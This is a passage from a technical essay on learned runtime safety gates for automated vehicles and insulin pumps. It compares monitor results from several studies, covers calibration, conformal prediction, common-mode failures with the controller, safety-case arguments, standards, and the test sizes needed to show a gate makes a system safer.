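The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that always answered "drive normally" would have scored 60%. The random split also presumably put different versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets, making the test easier. More importantly, the labels describe conditions rather than individual readings. In a version of the photographs on which the sign reader is 75% accurate, a quarter of the signs are misread, but all of them are labelled "drive normally". The 92% therefore measures how well the monitor recognises haze and blur, and the paper does not report how many misread signs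 it would catch. Vardal and colleagues present the work as a demonstration and say that the thresholds should come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

Salvi and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, labelled individual images instead. They ran a standard object detector on BDD100K, a collection of images from ordinary driving, and recorded whether it missed an object in each one. Their monitor uses the weather, type of road and time of day, along with measures such as brightness, contrast and blur, but not the image itself. It sorts these conditions into groups, each with a readable rule. The logic is "fuzzy", so a case can belong to a group to varying degrees. Training produced ten groups, and the rules marked two of them as unreliable.

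The researchers excluded those two groups from the operational design domain and tested the monitor on the remaining 87% of the 2,626 validation images. The object detector missed an object in roughly 41% of these images, and the monitor caught about 4% of those cases. They then counted only hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car directly ahead. The results below are calculated from the rates they report.

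| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images needlessly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 3% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Simple probabilistic classifier | 38% | 39% |
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |

None of the monitors clearly beat chance. A monitor that blocks 77% of images at random would catch about 77% of the hazards. Only about 0.5% of the images, or roughly a dozen, were hazardous misses, so the catch rates are very imprecise. The paper's abstract reports a larger safety gain than other monitors achieved, which a gain of zero does not support. Salvi and colleagues suggest that removing the bad conditions left little to gain, but their monitor caught none of the hazards that remained.

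This is probably because weather and brightness are weak predictors of whether the software has missed a particular car. The readable rules may be more useful for deciding where a vehicle should operate than for approving individual actions. A wrong output also does not always make an action dangerous, since 41% of the images contained a miss but only about one in 200 contained a hazardous one.

### Models that predict a collision or harm

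The remaining approach is to train on harm itself. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether a simulated car will crash within three seconds. The network's input is the last ten frames of messages inside Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, including detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned path and the steering and braking commands. The training signal comes from the simulator's crash record. The network outputs a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the threshold so that either 5% or 1% of frames from safe runs would raise an alarm.

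The table compares the network with time to collision, RSS and SelfOracle, an autoencoder that detects unfamiliar camera images. It gives the share of unsafe frames (those in the three seconds before a crash) that each method caught at the same false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Highway cut-in, 5% | Highway cut-in, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
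| RSS | 32% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| Learned collision predictor | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |

This is good evidence that a learned score can beat simple rules when both use the same imperfect perception. The learned score also warned earlier, on average more than two seconds before impact. But the fixed rules it was compared with are fairly weak. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) criticises time to collision for treating a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional, and proposes measuring the smallest constant relative acceleration that would avoid the collision. Cheng and colleagues did not test such a measure.

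The error rates would also be hard to accept in a gate. At roughly 20 frames per second, inferred from the data's 59 or so unsafe frames per crash, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm per second of safe driving on average, although in practice alarms come in clusters. A 1% rate means one every five seconds, and at that setting the network missed more than 80% of unsafe highway frames. Requiring three alarms in a row should remove many brief false alarms. With this rule at the 1% setting, the network caught 83% of intersection crashes but only a third of highway crashes.

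The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. When one alarm before a crash counted as a detection, SelfOracle caught 97% of highway crashes at the 5% setting and the learned predictor caught 81%. But random alarms in 5% of frames would hit at least one of the 59 frames before a crash 95% of the time. When a detection required ten alarms in a row, SelfOracle's detection rate fell to 12% and the learned predictor's to 35%.

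Real crashes are too scarce for anyone to label every moment of driving with a probability. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, trained on comparisons instead. Their network takes 13 measurements of two vehicles, such as their sizes, speeds and gap, and outputs a risk score R. The training data consist of pairs of moments in which one is presumably more dangerous:

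- a later moment in the build-up to a crash or near-crash, compared with an earlier one;
- a moment from such an event, compared with one from ordinary driving;
- a moment altered to have a smaller gap or higher closing speed, compared with the original.

The model calculates the probability that moment A is more dangerous than moment B as 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))), where R is the network's risk score for a moment. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the listed orderings. The 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences, taken from a US study of 100 cars, yielded about 10,000 comparisons per training run.

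At thresholds that caught between 90% and 100% of dangerous sequences, the network raised false alarms on an average of 3% of safe ones, compared with 16% for the best physical measure. The network's false-alarm rate rose to 14% when the researchers tested it on crashes from SHRP2, a larger US study that they had not used for training. The physical measures had rates of about 50% in that test. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) presents a different learned measure, which had a false-alarm rate of 24% in the same test. This measure models how much space drivers normally leave in a given context and flags unusually small gaps, so it needs no crash labels.

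These are the strongest results here on real driving, but the safe sequences omit many of the borderline cases in which a gate would be most likely to block needlessly. When Li and colleagues selected those sequences from the 100-car study, they excluded any with braking harder than 1.5 m/s² to avoid hidden hazards.

They also tried a more transparent design, whose weights an inspector can read. It is a weighted sum of two physical measures and the measure by Jiao and colleagues. On the 100-car data, its false-alarm rate was about 4%, nearly as low as the network's.

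Insulin gates can use the same approach by forecasting glucose after a dose, as Kwon and colleagues' system does. Training data are more plentiful because a sensor records the outcome of every dose, although severe lows are still rare.

### Turning a score into a probability

Li and colleagues' score ranks moments by danger but is not a probability. A gate that weighs risks against costs needs a calibrated score, meaning that a fraction p of all actions with score p turn out to be dangerous, or P(dangerous | score = p) = p.

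To check whether a gate's scores match how often danger occurs, a developer groups held-out cases by score and counts the dangerous ones in each group. Suppose 1,000 merges had scores of about 2% and 60 of them were dangerous. The observed rate is 6%, so the developer remaps 2% to 6% and corrects the other scores in the same way, usually with a smooth curve that keeps them in order.

If the score is calibrated, the developer can derive the threshold from the losses caused by each kind of error. Let p be the probability that permission would be wrong, L_w the loss from a wrong permission, and L_b the loss from a needless block. Blocking is better when p × L_w exceeds (1 − p) × L_b, which happens when p is above L_b/(L_b + L_w). If the loss from a wrong permission is 99 times as large, the threshold is 1%. A gate that understates risk threefold would then permit merges with a real risk of up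 to 3%.

A gate can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. If 50 of 1,000 merges are dangerous, a gate that scores every merge at 5% is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which 50 are dangerous. Calibration can also hide differences between groups. If one in eight of the merges scored at 2% happens at night, the score could be correct on average while the actual risk is 1% by day and 9% at night.

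### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a safety margin with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a model forecasts a patient's lowest glucose in the two hours after a dose, and the gate should permit the dose only if glucose will stay at or above 70 mg/dL.

1. Train the model, then set aside n other cases for calibration.
2. For each of these cases, subtract the actual value from the forecast. A positive error means that glucose fell lower than the model predicted.
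3. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new dose, subtract q from the forecast, and permit the dose only if the result is at least 70.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 5%, k is 950. If the 950th error is 28 mg/dL, a forecast of 105 gives a lower limit of 77 and the gate permits the dose. A forecast of 95 gives a lower limit of 67, so the gate blocks the dose.

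The guarantee is

P(actual value ≥ forecast − q) ≥ 1 − α

provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls within the first k is at least k/(n + 1). This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces a large q and a gate that blocks nearly everything. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 999 cases, the true figure would usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.4%.

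The guarantee also averages over all doses, most of which are safe, so it is much weaker than it sounds. If 50 of 1,000 doses are dangerous, the gate could permit all of them and still meet the guarantee, which allows 50 failures per 1,000. The average can also hide a high failure rate in rare conditions. If 20 of the 1,000 doses follow hard exercise, the limit could fail for 12 of them and for 38 of the other 980. The overall failure rate would be 5%, but the rate after exercise would be 60%. The 5% applies to all doses, not just permitted ones, so if the gate permits only half of them, up to 10% of the permitted doses could be harmful.

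One remedy is to calibrate on dangerous cases only. The developer collects the risk scores of n dangerous cases and sets the threshold just low enough to block all but a fraction α of them. This bounds the chance that the gate permits an action, given that the action is dangerous. But it needs at least 1/α − 1 dangerous cases, or 99 for a 1% rate. With fewer, the gate can guarantee that rate only by blocking every action. The highway test in *EvoEye* contained 25 crashes, so the lowest rate it could guarantee is 1 in 26, or about 4%. Its 1,475 unsafe frames don't lower that limit, because frames from the same crash are not separate cases.

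Exchangeability often does not hold, for example with new patients, a new season or an updated controller. Adaptive versions of the method widen the margin after each failure and narrow it after successes. This can keep the long-run failure rate near α, but the margin widens only after a failure has occurred. The adjustment also depends on observed outcomes, and when the gate blocks a dose, nobody can observe what that dose would have done.

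*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tests a method in simulation that, like conformal prediction, uses data to bound how far the true situation can differ from the software's output. The simulated car completed all 54 test drives safely with perfect perception, but only nine with learned perception. Correcting the learned perception within the bounds made 33 of the 45 unsafe drives safe. In the other 12, the true situation had fallen outside the bounds, so the paper's safety theorem no longer applied.

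### Distribution shift

Moving to the SHRP2 data set raised the false-alarm rate of Li and colleagues' network from 3% to 14%. Part of that rise came from the data, because the physical measures, which have no training data, also got worse, so the SHRP2 cases were probably harder. The move from simulation to real driving had a much larger effect. When trained only on simulated driving, the network raised false alarms on about 80% of safe real sequences. Adding simulated data to a small set of real data cut the rate from about 29% to 17%, but it made almost no difference when there was plenty of real data.

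Training on artificially degraded images, as Vardal and colleagues did, prepares a monitor for the degradations that the developer thought of. Their haze covers each image evenly, while real fog is thicker in the distance. An unfamiliar-input detector can add some protection against conditions that nobody anticipated, but it will also reject many harmless inputs. Changed conditions can also affect the learned gate itself. Fog that makes the sign reader unreliable may also make the gate worse at detecting that unreliability.

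### Too few dangerous examples, and labels that miss near-harms

Simulation can supply crashes, but random simulation mostly produces cases that the monitor already handles. Cheng and colleagues instead searched for scenarios in which their network was wrong, explored similar ones and retrained it on the results. On crashes that the original network had missed, the retrained network caught 40% of unsafe highway frames at the 5% setting, up from 25%. Adding the same number of random scenarios raised the share only to 29%. On the full highway test, the gain was smaller, from 47% to 54%. The search can find only crashes that the simulator can produce. The highway scenario had 20 adjustable settings, such as vehicle positions and speeds, so it could not produce a crash caused by a mattress falling off a lorry.

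The labels can also miss dangerous situations that end without harm. *EvoEye* labels a frame unsafe only if a crash follows within three seconds. If two cars miss each other by 10 centimetres, the network is trained to treat the situation as safe, and an alarm there counts as false. Similarly, a patient who feels their glucose dropping and eats sugar may prevent a severe low, and the dose then looks harmless in the medical record.

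Labelling near-crashes as dangerous, as Li and colleagues did, reduces this problem and provides more examples, but it does not show how often a near-crash becomes a crash. Extreme value theory can estimate that by fitting a curve to the most severe near-crashes and extending it to the point of collision. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), researchers have used it to estimate short-term crash risk on road networks in three US cities. The estimate assumes that crashes lie on the same curve as near-crashes, which seems doubtful when a driver never saw the other car. A developer would also still have to turn the estimate into a limit on what the car may do.

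### When the controller and the gate fail together

A gate is most useful when it works in the situations where the controller fails. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous merge once in 1,000 attempts and the gate misses one dangerous merge in 20. If the errors are independent, a dangerous merge gets through once in 20,000 attempts. Now suppose glare causes half of the controller's errors, and the gate misses every dangerous merge in glare but still only one in 20 otherwise. The gate then misses 52.5% of dangerous merges, and one gets through about every 1,900 attempts. On a test set without glare, the gate could still miss only one in 20.

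Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe the same problem in an underwater vehicle. One blurred sonar image can make the software miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there and misjudge distances, so a developer can't just multiply together the confidence in each function. They propose modelling the dependencies, which would give a more accurate estimate of the risk but would not make the gate better at catching the errors.

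Shared training data can produce the same effect without any sensor fault. If the data contain no overturned lorries, the controller's network may fail to recognise one, and a gate that learned from the same data may score the scene as safe. Shared labels can do this too, because both networks learn the same labelling mistakes. The gate may even take its inputs from the controller. For example, the collision predictor in *EvoEye* uses Apollo's list of detected objects. The steering and braking commands carry some separate information, but they come from software that relies on the same list.

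Training a gate on the controller's recorded errors helps only with errors that appear in the data, and a retrained controller may make different ones. Using different sensors protects against a fault in one of them, though heavy rain can impair both a camera and a laser scanner. Disagreement between differently designed networks may also reveal errors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines such a comparison with a detector of unfamiliar scenes. In an initial qualitative test, both parts worked separately, but the researchers had not yet tested the switch to a fallback. Comparing networks reveals nothing when they make the same mistake. To find out how often that happens, a developer has to measure the gate's miss rate on cases in which the controller was wrong.

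## What must a safety case show when the gate is learned?

A gate that misses few of the controller's errors can still be unsafe if it watches for the wrong hazards, reacts too late or triggers a dangerous fallback. A safety case has to address each of these possibilities, and the evidence available for a learned gate differs from that for a fixed rule.

### The argument for a merge

For the merging car, the top claim might be that dangerous merges, and dangers caused by the gate's own blocks, together occur in no more than one merge in 10,000. Five claims support it:

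1. The gate monitors the right hazards. The evidence is a hazard analysis.
2. It detects dangerous merges. The evidence is a proof, test results or both.
3. It does so in time for the fallback to work. The evidence is timing measurements.
4. The fallback is safe. The evidence is braking trials and simulation.
5. The gate does not share the controller's failures. The evidence is an analysis of what the two have in common, and tests on cases that the controller got wrong.

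Someone still has to show that these claims add up to the top claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-case templates at the consultancy Adelard for Britain's defence laboratory, see nothing remarkable in the structure of such a case. The difficult part, in their view, is the reasoning that joins the claims. One way to join them is to add up the ways in which a merge can go wrong:

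risk per merge ≤ u + r × (m + t + f) + n × h

Here u is the chance of a danger that the gate does not monitor, and r is the chance that the controller proposes a merge that the gate should block. Given such a proposal, m is the chance that the gate misses it, t the chance that it blocks too late, and f the chance that the fallback fails. The last term multiplies n, the chance of a needless block, by h, the chance that such a block creates a danger. The sum is an upper limit because it counts some overlapping failures twice.

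Suppose u is one in a million, r is one in 1,000, m is 5%, t is 1%, f is 2%, n is 5% and h is one in 10,000. The total is about one in 11,600, which meets the target. If glare causes both the controller and the gate to fail, so that m rises to 52.5% as in the earlier example, the total is about one in 1,800 and the safety case fails. Independence between the controller and the gate is the reason to believe that a miss rate measured on a test set also applies to this controller's mistakes, although it has no term of its own in the calculation.

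The safety argument for the gate is only one branch of the vehicle's safety case. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of runtime checks on robots and vehicles, treats these checks as one layer alongside robust perception, redundant hardware and human oversight.

### Proof, estimate and judgement

| Claim | Fixed rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Right hazards | Judgement that the list is complete; coverage is readable from the rule | Same judgement; coverage needs a test for each hazard |
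| Detection | Proof, if measurements and assumptions hold; estimated measurement error | Estimated miss rate; proof of narrow properties at most |
| Timing | Provable computing time; warning time follows from the limit | Provable computing time; estimated warning time |
| Safe fallback | Proof from every state at the limit, within a vehicle model | Estimate, or a proof that covers many more states |
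| Independence | Inspection of shared parts; estimated joint failures | Same, with shared training data and labels added |

No proof can show that a hazard list is complete, so this claim depends on expert judgement for both kinds of gate. With a written rule, an engineer can at least compare the rule with the list. Tsai and Hariri's driving-safety gates missed every trip-level fault, and anyone who read their rules could have predicted it. A learned gate's coverage depends on its labels. Cheng and colleagues' collision predictor treats a near miss as safe because no crash followed, and a reviewer couldn't discover that from its weights. The developer of a learned gate therefore has to review the labelling rule and test each listed hazard separately. The model may also respond to dangers that nobody listed, but the developer can't claim those as covered in a safety case until someone tests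 for them.

The two kinds of gate differ most in detection. Strauss and Mitsch could prove that a following-distance rule prevents collisions under its assumptions, but the accuracy of the measurements still had to be estimated. A learned gate usually has no such proof. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, do not expect formal safety proofs for complex AI systems at this stage, partly because the systems' behaviour depends on data. A narrower proof may be possible for a small model. For Li and colleagues' 13-input network, an engineer could in principle try to prove that the score never falls when closing speed rises and all other inputs stay the same. This would rule out one absurd kind of error, but it would not give a miss rate.

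What any gate observes limits what it can detect. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system, defines a gate as sound if it permits an action only when the action is acceptable in every possible situation consistent with the gate's observations. Suppose a car is about to merge, and glare washes out the camera image so that an empty lane and a lane with a van look identical. A sound gate that has only this image must block the merge, even though the lane may be empty. To avoid both wrong permissions and needless blocks, the gate would need another sensor that can tell the two situations apart, because a better model of the same image could not.

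Most learned gates are not sound in this sense, because training tends to make a gate permit an action when danger is rare among similar-looking cases, even if it is not absent. The safety case therefore has to make a claim about the gate's failure rate. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise recommend arguing for a learned gate's reliability instead of its correctness when it can't be fully verified. How much test data is needed to support the claimed rate is a statistical question.

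A neural network of fixed size does the same number of calculations for every input, so engineers can often bound its computing time about as well as they can a rule's. It is harder to know how early the score will cross the threshold. Cheng and colleagues' predictor gave more than two seconds of warning on average, which is longer than the 1.64 seconds needed for full braking from a closing speed of 60 km/h. But many of the warnings could still have come too late, so the safety case needs to give the share of dangerous merges in which the warning came early enough. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the warning, by almost half a second for ten alarms at 20 frames per second.

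A fixed rule has a known boundary, so engineers can try to prove that fallback braking succeeds from every state on it. Nobody can list the states in which a learned gate will block, so a proof would have to cover every state in which it might. Some of those states are bad ones in which to start a fallback. For example, if the score crosses the threshold when the car is halfway into the next lane, braking may be worse than finishing the merge.

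Engineers can establish part of the independence claim by inspecting whether the controller and gate share a camera, computer or power supply. Inspection cannot show whether the two tend to fail in the same situations. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five sensors that each detect 90% of objects. If their errors are independent, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But if all five miss the same 5% of objects, because objects of that kind were missing from all the training data, the vote detects only about 95%, even though each sensor still detects 90% overall. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, therefore calls for testing safeguards together as well as individually.

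### The trusted-checker argument

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a mathematical form to the idea behind Simplex, that a simple, trusted gate can spare engineers from verifying the controller. Its system has a complex channel A, which certainly contains faults, and a channel B so simple and well analysed that it may contain none. In a gated vehicle, A would be the controller and B the gate.

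Since the two channels may fail together, Littlewood and Rushby do not multiply their failure rates. They use the probability that B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

The system fails only if both the controller (channel A) and the gate (channel B) fail, and the gate can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect gate fails every time the controller does, so the system fails whenever the controller fails and the gate is imperfect. These two events are independent because whether the gate has a fault doesn't depend on how difficult the present situation is. If the controller proposes a dangerous merge once in 1,000 attempts, and engineers are 99% confident that the gate has no faults that matter, the bound is one dangerous merge in 100,000 attempts, and calculating it doesn't require measuring how often the gate misses the controller's errors.

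The 99% is still a judgement, and someone who overestimates the gate may also overestimate the controller, especially if one team built both. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, derived more cautious bounds that don't require the assessor to know how doubts about the gate and the controller are related. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, extended the approach to a checker that is only "quasi-perfect". They stress that the original bound applies in special cases, where the checker is simple enough that it could really be perfect.

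Every learned gate tested so far misses some dangerous actions, so the probability that a learned gate is imperfect is 1. The bound then becomes one in 1,000, the same as for the controller with no gate. The gate may still be useful, but the developer has to demonstrate this by measuring how often it misses the controller's errors. The same applies to a fixed rule that relies on learned perception.

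### What remains when the checker is learned

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that many gates will need learned perception because other road users are hard to detect without it. They still want to place as little trust as possible in the learned parts, and favour several layers of protection, with conventionally engineered components where these are adequate. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls for research on checkers that use AI but differ in design from what they check and demonstrably fail less often.

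There is some reason to think such checkers are possible. A gate has to check only one thing about one proposed action. It doesn't have to choose a route, keep passengers comfortable or decide when to merge, so its model can be smaller and easier to test. But much of the difficulty in driving is seeing other vehicles and predicting what they will do, and the gate has to do that too. The advantage seems real to me only where the check avoids the hard part of the task.

 

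A common reply is to add a fixed rule as an outer limit on the learned gate, so that the car merges only if both permit it. Any guarantee that the rule provides then holds even if the learned gate wrongly permits a merge, as long as the gate cannot override the rule's blocks and the fallback can cope with the extra blocks the gate adds.

In the invented counts from the first table, a two-second rule blocks 30 of the 50 dangerous merges and 10 of the 950 safe ones. Suppose a learned gate catches 17 of the remaining 20 dangerous merges but also blocks another 40 safe ones. Together they let through three dangerous merges and block 50 safe ones. A four-second rule alone also lets through three, but it blocks 140 safe ones. If the learned gate stops working on an unfamiliar road, up to 20 dangerous merges get through, but the two-second rule still blocks the other 30, provided its measurements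 are right.

The limit bounds the learned gate, but so loosely that the gate must still catch many dangerous merges. For those 20 merges, the safety case still rests on a measured miss rate. A tight limit would make the learned gate almost unnecessary.

The reply works better for insulin pumps than for cars. A cap on insulin on board relies on the pump's own record of what it has delivered and an assumption about how quickly insulin wears off. It uses no camera or learned model, so it shares much less with the controller. A car's outer limit requires data on where the van is, ideally from a different sensor.

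### Methods for building the case

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, mainly helps with the detection claim. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out its six stages, which would apply to a merge gate as follows:

1. Define the gate's role in the car, the environment and the relevant hazards.
2. Turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate at night.
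3. Specify and check the data for training and testing.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in doing so.
5. Verify it on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Install it in the car and check that the car still meets its safety requirements.

Each stage of AMLAS has an argument pattern, a partly written section of the safety case that the developer completes with details of the system. AMLAS covers models trained offline on labelled examples, so it wouldn't cover a gate that keeps learning in use. It starts from safety requirements that a separate hazard analysis has to supply. A developer can use it to organise the evidence that a gate misses no more than 5% of dangerous merges, but not to show that 5% is low enough. When verification reveals a weakness, the developer collects more data. After several rounds the developer has learned a good deal about the verification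 set, so the final miss rate should be measured on data not used in those rounds.

The Adelard templates cover the rest of the argument in more detail, including whether there is an operating region that is both safe and useful, and whether that region is easier to assure than the learned component itself. Bloomfield and colleagues divide gates into those that monitor the environment, the internal health of the model, and its behaviour. They use machine learning in the sensor but not in the gates, since it could make a gate's behaviour impossible to verify. This is reasonable, but their worked argument therefore does not cover a learned gate. They also acknowledge that a behaviour gate isn't feasible where the acceptable region is hard to define. Merging in heavy traffic is arguably such a case, and a learned gate would be most attractive there.

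Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start from a finished safety case and ask what could make each claim false after the vehicle enters service. For each answer, they specify what to monitor and what should trigger action. In their example, a claim about pedestrian detection comes into question if the fleet misses 10% more pedestrians per 1,000 miles than the tests predicted. Other triggers include a camera not calibrated for more than six months, images outside the range of the test data, and an unapproved software version. These monitors check whether the safety case still holds. Most of them do not decide whether to permit the next action, so they supplement a gate rather than replace it.

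The pedestrian trigger is hard to use. A vehicle does not usually detect its own misses, so someone has to find them another way, such as with a second sensor or by reviewing recordings. Small counts also vary by chance. If the tests predict 100 misses over some distance, a fleet that performs exactly as predicted will record 110 or more about one time in six. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy require an investigation after a trigger, not an automatic shutdown, which seems right given how often a trigger could be a false alarm. Their example is illustrative, and they left in-service evaluation to later work.

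### What the standards add

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. In its version of the trusted-checker argument, a developer can split a grade D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, so that the checker meets grade D and the controller needs only ordinary quality management. If the checker is a neural network, grade D applies to the component for which the 2018 edition offers the least guidance, because its software methods are designed for program logic that people write and review.

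A learned gate can also miss a van when its code and hardware work as designed but the model is not good enough. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of insufficiency. Developers following it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous scenarios, and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts both approaches to AI components in road vehicles, including their data, and calls for an assurance argument. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the safety of the whole automated driving system and replaced the technical report ISO/TR 4804.

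UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, lists what a developer's safety case for an autonomous product must address, including machine learning, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a minimum level of performance for all products. Ullrich and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2024 and found that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in covering data dependence and the full system life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800, published the following month, addresses some of these shortcomings. But none of these standards sets a maximum miss rate for a learned gate, so the developer still has to choose one and justify it.

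The general standard closest to the question is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, such as a learned gate, from a non-AI safety function, such as a fixed outer limit, that protects people from an AI-controlled machine. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives information and guidance but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. The first will set requirements for both arrangements, according to the project description in *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. The second gives guidance, and the third gives examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

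### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others object that safety cases invite confirmation bias. The people who write one usually want approval, and the format requires them to collect reasons why the system is safe. For example, after a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that work on its safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

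Learned gates make this problem worse because they give the safety case's author more results to choose from. For example, the detector of unfamiliar images in Cheng and colleagues' highway test looked excellent when a single alarm counted as a detection, but poor when ten in a row were required. An author could report only the first result without writing anything false. Authors can be similarly selective when comparing a gate with an existing system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than a baseline that nobody formally certified.

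One remedy is to write the objections into the case. Bloomfield and colleagues call them "defeaters" and list examples for gates, such as insufficient independence from the sensor or tests that don't cover the whole operating region. They also suggest a counter-case, written to refute the claim. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy likewise attach challenges, and the evidence that would support them, to individual claims. Recording objections makes gaps easier to see, but an author biased towards approval can choose weak ones and answer them too easily. Bloomfield and colleagues brought in outside experts from Germany and the United States to look for defeaters, which should help.

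Independent assessment deals more directly with the incentives of the safety case's author. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check a safety case's evidence and consistency before approval. For a learned gate, reading the documents would not be enough, since the developer chose the test data, the threshold and the definition of a detection. An assessor could fix the threshold and the definition before testing begins, and keep dangerous cases that the developer has never seen. If those cases came from the controller's errors, they would also test the claim that the gate fails independently of the controller, on which much of the calculated risk depends.

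## How much evidence shows that a gate makes the system safer?

An assessor has to decide how many dangerous cases to collect and hold back for a final test. Suppose a controller proposes a deadly action once per 1,000 hours of driving, and the target is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour (one per ten million hours), the indicative figure in the EU's approval rules. If every deadly action that gets past the gate kills one person, the gate may miss at most one deadly action in 10,000, since 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻⁷. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent dangerous cases, and the gate has to catch all of them.

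### The rule of three

A gate that misses a fraction m of dangerous actions has a (1 − m)^n chance of catching n independent ones in a row. The developer needs n to be large enough that a gate at the limit would do this only 5% of the time. For small m, (1 − m)^n is approximately e^(−mn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so n must be about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. If m is 1/10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 cases.

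The controller produces one dangerous case per 1,000 hours, so collecting the 30,000 needed on the road would take 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about eight years. Testing the gate separately saves no time here, because applying the rule of three to deaths (3 divided by 10⁻⁷) also gives 30 million hours. It saves time only if the developer can produce dangerous cases faster than the controller does, for example in a simulator.

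The developer needs far fewer cases if most misses are survivable. If only one miss in 100 is fatal, the gate can miss one dangerous action in 100 and still meet the target, and about 300 cases are enough. But the developer then needs evidence that only one miss in 100 is fatal. If the real figure is one in 20, perhaps because the gate's misses cluster at high speed, the risk of death is five times the target. A gate at this limit would also let through a dangerous action every 100,000 hours, and some of those actions would injure people without killing them.

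Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean a 95% chance that the gate meets the limit. Even a good gate is likely to fail a test that allows no misses. A gate that misses one dangerous action in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a miss. A developer can allow for some misses by planning a larger test.

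| Misses allowed in the test | Cases needed, limit of 1 in 10,000 | Cases needed, limit of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 470 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 630 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 770 |

The developer has to choose the row before testing starts. A developer who begins with 30,000 cases and moves down a row after each miss gets several chances to pass, so the real confidence is below 95%.

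All these figures assume that the test cases are independent and drawn in the proportions expected in use. If a developer takes 300 scenes and varies each one 100 times by nudging a car's position, the 30,000 results may contain little more information than the original 300. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which even small correlations between successive outcomes significantly changed the conclusions. The same calculations apply to clinical trials of insulin pumps, since episodes of severely low blood sugar are rare.

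### Why the two error rates don't multiply

It would be much cheaper to measure how often the controller errs, measure the gate's miss rate on staged dangers, and multiply. But some situations, such as driving into glare, are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby give the correct formula for two imperfect channels:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure rates of the controller and the gate, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing in a particular situation. The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

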